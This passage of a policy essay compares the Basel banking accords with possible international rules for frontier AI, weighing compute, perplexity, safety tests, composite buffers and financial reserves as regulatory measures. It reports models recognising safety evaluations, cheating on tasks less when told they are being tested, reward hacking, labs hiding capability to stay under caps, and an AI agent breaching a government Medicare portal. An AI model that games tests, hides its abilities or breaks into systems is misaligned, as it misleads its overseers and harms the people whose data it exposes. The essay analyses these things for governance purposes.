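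Excluding American models would also hurt Europe more than excluding foreign banks would have hurt New York or London, which had plenty of domestic banks to replace them. European businesses rely heavily on American models, so a ban would deprive them of tools that their foreign competitors could still use. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the rules. An EU threat to exclude developers would be most credible if Britain, Japan and South Korea joined it, since a developer could not then dismiss Europe as one difficult market.

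China's absence from the network of institutes is a bigger gap. In the 1980s American bankers feared Japanese competition most, but Japan was an American ally and a member of the Basel Committee, and its banks badly wanted to operate in New York. Thomas says Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of American models. Chinese developers also have a large home market, so exclusion from the American one would hurt them less than it would have hurt Japan's banks. The original accord did not include China either, but Chinese banks were not then competing for the same customers.

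Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around President Xi's three-day visit to the White House. A month earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving further apart. A dialogue is still far from a common rule, but a committee could begin without China if its members were willing to lose some business, as the United States and Britain would have had to do if Japan had refused.

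Open-weight models would weaken any form of exclusion. Their developers publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A safety rule that covered only closed models would therefore keep a dangerous capability behind safeguards for a few months and then lose much of its effect.

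The gap also affects how much of its lead a company would lose by obeying a rule. A developer that finished a model and then waited 30 days for a review would lose about a third of a three-month lead. It would lose much less if the examiners worked while the developer was still running its own tests, which is one reason for developers to want examiners on their premises.

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem with non-bank lenders, which the accord does not cover. Thomas suggests placing the duty on whoever offers an open-weight model to others. The regulator would test such models at public expense and list those that passed. A company could deploy only listed models, and would have to swear that it had not weakened their safeguards. This might work for businesses, which account for most use. It would not stop an individual who downloads a model at home, and Thomas does not claim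 that it would.

### Whether a crisis has forced the issue

The 1988 accord grew out of two crises: the bank failures of 1974, which brought supervisors together, and the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, which gave Congress a reason to demand that banks hold more capital. AI has had incidents, but none on that scale. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the breach unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. In Germany, a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's banks drew attention to the planned institute.

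These incidents have changed some policies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing in October to call for international regulation. The incidents may bring officials from different countries together to discuss AI, roughly as Herstatt's collapse did for banking.

But besides frightening people, the crisis of 1982 gave Congress something to bargain with, because the banks needed its vote on the IMF money. An AI disaster would not necessarily do the same, because the company responsible might not need anything from legislators. AI companies do, however, want one set of rules in place of many. The US House of Representatives voted in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law. Congress could offer the companies that protection from state laws in exchange for a binding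 federal standard. This would be the closest equivalent to the bargain of 1983, and it would not require a disaster.

### Examiners inside the companies

The Basel Committee relies on national supervisors to inspect banks. In the United States, some of their examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. A common capital ratio would mean little if supervisors could not see banks' records.

Anthropic itself compared outside evaluators to resident bank examiners in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove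 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

AI has made the most progress on this condition, and in one respect its arrangement is better than banking's, because METR can tell the public what it sees, while bank examiners keep most of their findings secret. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot switch to another authority. METR can only report, and Anthropic chose METR and decided how much it could see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select.

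Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which rated the securities of their own customers. They propose putting long-term funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, into the same agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas relies more on the makeup of the regulator's board. He would give independent members a majority of two or three seats, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

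Even strong examiners would not be enough. German supervisors had to approve banks' risk models, and the banks still reported estimates well below the defaults that followed. Examiners of AI models would face the same difficulty, and uncertainty over what to measure would make it worse. But a committee could not compare countries' enforcement without examiners, and people are now learning to do the job.

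### What would make the model workable

The most important change would be an American law that required independent testing before a frontier model's release and gave the tester a right of access to the model. It would bind most of the leading developers and give the United States a reason to spread the rule abroad. American companies would also have a reason to want the same rule for their foreign competitors, as American banks did after the law of 1983. An executive order would be weaker, since the next president could cancel it.

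A second government would then have to join. Two countries that already supervised banks in similar ways reached the agreement of January 1987 after only three months of formal discussion. Google has suggested that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. An agreement on those terms between the United States and either Britain or the EU would be a good sign, provided each side could reject approvals based on careless tests. Britain would first need a law giving its institute the right to access models.

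Governments could make a more modest agreement without any new law. The Basel Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, only divided the work of supervision. AI regulators could likewise agree on who tests a model first, how long the others must wait and what the first tester must tell them. If they had agreed on this before September 2026, the White House might have had no reason to cut off the British institute, or would at least have had to break a promise to do it.

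The European Commission will face another test when it first finds a frontier developer in serious breach of the AI Act. If it imposes a substantial penalty and keeps it in place despite American objections, other governments will learn that a large market can enforce such a rule. If it gives in to those objections, a committee would have little means of enforcing its standards while the US government remains opposed.

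An agreement with China could come later and might begin with a promise to report serious incidents. For open-weight models, the sign to look for is cloud companies in several countries refusing to host any that fail a common test. Until some of these things happen, a Basel-style committee could improve tests and build trust between officials, but the companies and their home governments would decide whether to follow its advice.

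## Whether frontier AI has a measure that can do the work of the capital ratio

Even a committee with strong legal powers would need a measurable quantity for its standard. The Basel Committee had the capital ratio, which was usable for four reasons. Every bank's ratio was in the same unit. The ratio came from accounts that auditors already checked for other purposes. Regulators could raise the minimum gradually, for example from 7.25% to 8%. And capital absorbs losses, so a bank that raised its ratio by adding capital became safer.

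The capital ratio fell short of this in practice, as the hidden losses of Japanese banks showed, but AI regulators would start with much less.

| Candidate | Same unit for every firm | Records that outsiders can check | Can be tightened by degrees | Absorbs harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, through computing bills and logs | Yes | No |
| Perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) | Only if all labs use the same text | Not yet | Yes | No |
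| Safety test results | Only within one test | Some, if outsiders run the test | Yes | No |
| Composite buffers | Not yet | Few | Yes | No, but they trigger safeguards |
| Financial reserves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only harm that money can repair |

The last column matters most. A capital ratio divides protection (capital) by risk (risk-weighted assets), and the first three candidates at best estimate the risk. A bank that falls below its required ratio can issue shares and go on lending, but a lab that reaches a limit on compute has to stop or train a smaller model. The lab therefore has a strong reason to dispute the measure or find a way around it.

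### Training compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and two laws already use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

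Compute is an attractive measure because, as Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, cloud companies already meter and bill it. Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs, with independent evaluators setting a multiplier for each developer. For a run of 10^26 operations, a careful lab with a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10^25 operations, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split a run into pieces to stay below a threshold.

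A more serious difficulty is that labs keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, so outsiders cannot reliably work out a model's compute without seeing the lab's records.

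Those models fall below California's line, although a company that has trained even one larger model still has duties under the law. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, calls the figure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. A commenter replies that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest may have used more compute, and guesses that methods new in 2026 made compute about three times as effective.

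If methods improved that much every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. Basel I had the same problem with mortgages, whose risk weight stayed at 50% while the loans became much riskier. Regulators could lower the threshold on a schedule, but it would cover many harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

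Compute would work better as a backstop, which is how Basel III uses the leverage ratio. Compute is a crude measure, but a lab would find it hard to misstate the amount used for a large training run if the cloud company reported it too. Regulators would need a separate measure to catch models that become dangerous on little compute.

### Perplexity

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving a probability to every token that might come next. The table shows the probabilities two models gave to the four tokens that actually came next in a short text.

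| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 50% | 50% |
| Second token | 25% | 50% |
| Third token | 80% | 80% |
| Fourth token | 10% | 20% |
| All four (the probabilities multiplied) | 1% | 4% |
| Loss (the average of −ln *p*) | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity (*e* raised to the loss) | 3.16 | 2.24 |

A perplexity of 3.16 means that Model A was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Labs measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, they reward the model for completing tasks well.

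Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this number to slow AI development. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures and suggests that labs agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to a rise in the typical probability of the right token from 37% to 47%.

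Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure, because it improves when a lab finds a more efficient training method. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that perplexity has remained informative while many tests of ability have become obsolete. Regulators could also lower the limit in small steps, but how long each step lasted would vary. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A step of 0.02 in loss would have lasted about eleven months at the old pace but lasts less than seven weeks at the new one.

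If a bank loses another dollar on its loans, it needs another dollar of capital. No such rule connects a change in an AI model's loss, meaning its prediction error, to a change in danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

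Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The next table gives the figures for four OpenAI models and their scores on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
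| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Most of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, and that this may be the more dangerous path. A model trained by reward can learn to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

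Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave out, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the best closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because labs under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

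Banks did much the same under Basel I, when they replaced two-year credit lines with 364-day ones that needed no capital. A cap would also tempt labs to make their models look worse at prediction than they are, much as banks were tempted into understating their risks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, yet it could be extremely capable.

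A subtler version would be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give one token in every fifty a probability of one in a million instead of one half. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 13.1, which raises the average by 0.26 to 1.02 and makes the model look weaker than GPT-3.5. Larsen and colleagues think auditors who could read the training code and data would notice crude tricks, and could briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure that anyone could define gaming clearly when a lab might have genuine reasons for changing its training method.

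Nobody can currently compare two labs' scores, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. This is the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could assemble a shared set of texts without much trouble, and Ivanov's results give some support to this. After adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens, he got nearly the same result whether he used code, web pages or other material.

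The larger fix is to add a second limit, on the capability of the finished model. With a limit of 145 on Anthropic's index as well as 0.89 on loss, the rule would have stopped both o3 and GPT-4.5. The two measures would also be hard to game together, because a lab that sells a model wants customers to see a high capability score. This protection disappears if the lab keeps the model for its own use, since it then has no customers to impress.

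Neither limit would stop labs from discovering better methods and saving them for later. Larsen and colleagues worry that a lab could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed, or that someone could steal the methods. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

### Safety test results

Regulators care less about how well a model predicts text than about whether it will help a criminal or disobey its users. Safety tests measure this more directly by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and counting how often it does.

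Test results mean little if the model behaves differently outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) describes test awareness in Chinese models rising from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

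A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether models do change it is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

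OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving it a false purpose also made a significant difference, and moved the results the other way.

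No fixed correction to test results would work for every model, because these studies disagree even about the direction of the bias. A regulator could correct for a bias of known size and direction, for example by multiplying the test result by five if models always cheated five times as often in real use as in tests.

More testing would not solve this either. Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tries without a failure to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 tries. If the model can recognise the test, those results might show only how it behaves during tests.

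Basing the surcharge on yearly averages would stop large banks from lowering it by shrinking for a day in December. The equivalent for AI is to measure how models behave in ordinary use over a long period. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behavior in tests and in real use for this reason. A regulator would need access to the company's logs, with users' private information removed. It would have no such data for a model that nobody had used yet, so it would still need tests before release, and could use later records to judge how far to trust them.

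### Mehta's composite buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to combine several of these measures in a scheme modelled on Basel III. It covers models that labs use internally for research and other work, which are often more capable than the ones they have released. Each model would have three scores:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is *C* × *A* × *R*. *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far.
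- Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the expert is independent of the lab and has deeper access to the model.
- The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also from 0 to 1, shows how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure.

A lab would need a larger "buffer" of safeguards, rather than money, for a model with a high ECAR, few red-team hours or a low robustness score. These safeguards could include cutting the model off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment and bringing in outside auditors. Requirements would tighten when capabilities were rising quickly across the industry, and the most important labs would face stricter ones, as G-SIBs do.

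The formula for red-team hours would give labs a good reason to give outside testers full access. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1.0 for testers who can inspect the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts. If the independence weight were 0.3 for a lab's own staff and 1.0 for outsiders, a thousand hours by staff with full access would count as 300, and a thousand by outsiders who can only send prompts would count as 200. But 400 hours by outsiders with full access would count as the full 400. The score measures effort, however, so a thousand hours of careless testing would count as much as a thousand hours of good testing unless someone judged the quality.

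ECAR depends even more on judgement. With compute of 10^26, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, a model scores 4 × 10^25. If its developer uses 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the score falls by more than half, to 1.8 × 10^25. Mehta compares this to banks choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models, and proposes a remedy like Basel's. Regulators would publish a standard table for assigning the factors, labs would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and the standard score would set a floor. If that floor were 72.5% of the standard score, as in Basel, the lab in this example could not report less than 2.9 × 10^25.

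A floor would not fix the problem of measuring autonomy and reach relative to the leading system. If every lab's models became twice as autonomous, their values for *A* would not change, and the scores would not reflect the kind of industry-wide increase in risk that the scheme is meant to detect. Mehta partly covers this by also watching for models that cross set levels on tests of dangerous abilities. An absolute scale for autonomy would solve this more directly, if evaluators could agree on one.

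Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with Basel fails when it comes to checking the numbers. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so an auditor can find figures that do not fit, but there is no such check on an autonomy score of 0.8. Nobody has yet tried the three scores on a real lab, and Mehta accepts that ratios and buffers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. A trial at one lab, with several teams scoring the same models separately, would show whether the scores depend mainly on the model or on who assigns them.

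### Financial reserves

Some people with experience of banking want to copy capital requirements more literally by making labs hold money against the risk that their models misbehave. In one version, the reserve would be 1–3% of the revenue from a narrow system whose outputs developers can mostly prove correct, and 20–35% or more of the revenue from a highly capable model that nobody can inspect. Labs would then have a financial reason to make their models safer or easier to check.

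Unlike the other candidates, a financial reserve has a common unit, auditors can verify it, and regulators can raise the requirement one percentage point at a time. But the reserve is only the part of a capital ratio that absorbs losses. To decide whether a lab should hold 3% or 30%, regulators would still have to measure how dangerous its models were, with all the difficulties described above.

An ordinary capital ratio would not constrain many technology companies. A lab that has raised nearly all its money by selling shares already has equity close to 100% of its assets. It may lack money it could quickly pay to victims, because it has spent the funds on chips and research. The rule would have to require liquid assets, which are different from bank capital.

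A bad loan reduces a bank's capital automatically. But if an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, the loss falls on the hospital and its patients unless the law makes the developer liable. With such a law, a developer's reserves could work reasonably well for data breaches, fraud and other harms that a court can price.

Reserves would do much less about a catastrophe. Suppose a lab has revenue of $40 billion and a 30% reserve of $12 billion, and its shareholders' other assets in the company are worth $100 billion. It is considering a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. Without the reserve, the shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $1 billion. With the reserve, it is $1.12 billion. The reserve would cover about 0.1% of the damage and hardly change the lab's decision. If the harm included large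 numbers of deaths, no payment would repair it. Mehta makes the related point that a central bank can stop a banking panic by supplying money, but nobody has an equivalent way to stop a misaligned system that is already spreading.

Basel I also shows that a reserve can lose its value just when it is needed. Japanese banks counted unrealised share gains as capital, and these gains shrank in the same crash that damaged their borrowers. Shares in a lab or in other AI companies would probably collapse after an AI disaster too. Regulators could therefore require labs to hold reserves in government bonds and contribute to a common fund, which would cover larger claims and give each lab a reason to worry about the others' safety. For harms too large for any fund to cover, regulators would have to rely on rules that stop a lab from building or deploying a model that could cause them.

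### How to tell whether a measure tracks risk

Researchers could test AI measures much as Haldane and Madouros tested bank ratios, by how well they predict trouble. Labs would record every model's compute, perplexity, capability and test results before release, and researchers would then count serious incidents per million hours of use. A measure would be useful if models that scored as riskier later had more incidents, even among models of similar capability.

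Incident counts would need careful interpretation, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not. The AI Security Institute also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A falling count could therefore mean safer models or poorer detection. Auditors could estimate how much a company misses by staging incidents and seeing how many its monitors catch.

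A measure also has to stay reliable once companies can gain by manipulating it. Ivanov's method could help reveal such manipulation, as the German study of default estimates did for banks. In his data, perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the differences in capability. Researchers could fit the same relationship to closed models before any limit took effect. If the regulated models later proved much more capable than their perplexity predicted, their developers would be either hiding the strength of their pretraining or relying more on reinforcement learning, and auditors would know which models to examine. For compute, the warning sign would be a cluster of training runs just under 10^26 operations.

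None of these tests can use the worst outcomes, because nobody wants even one to happen. Regulators would have to assume that the models most prone to small failures are also the most prone to large ones. That may be wrong for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. Evaluators could test for this by giving models chances to cause increasingly serious harm in a realistic simulation, but the result would be valid only if the model did not recognise the simulation.
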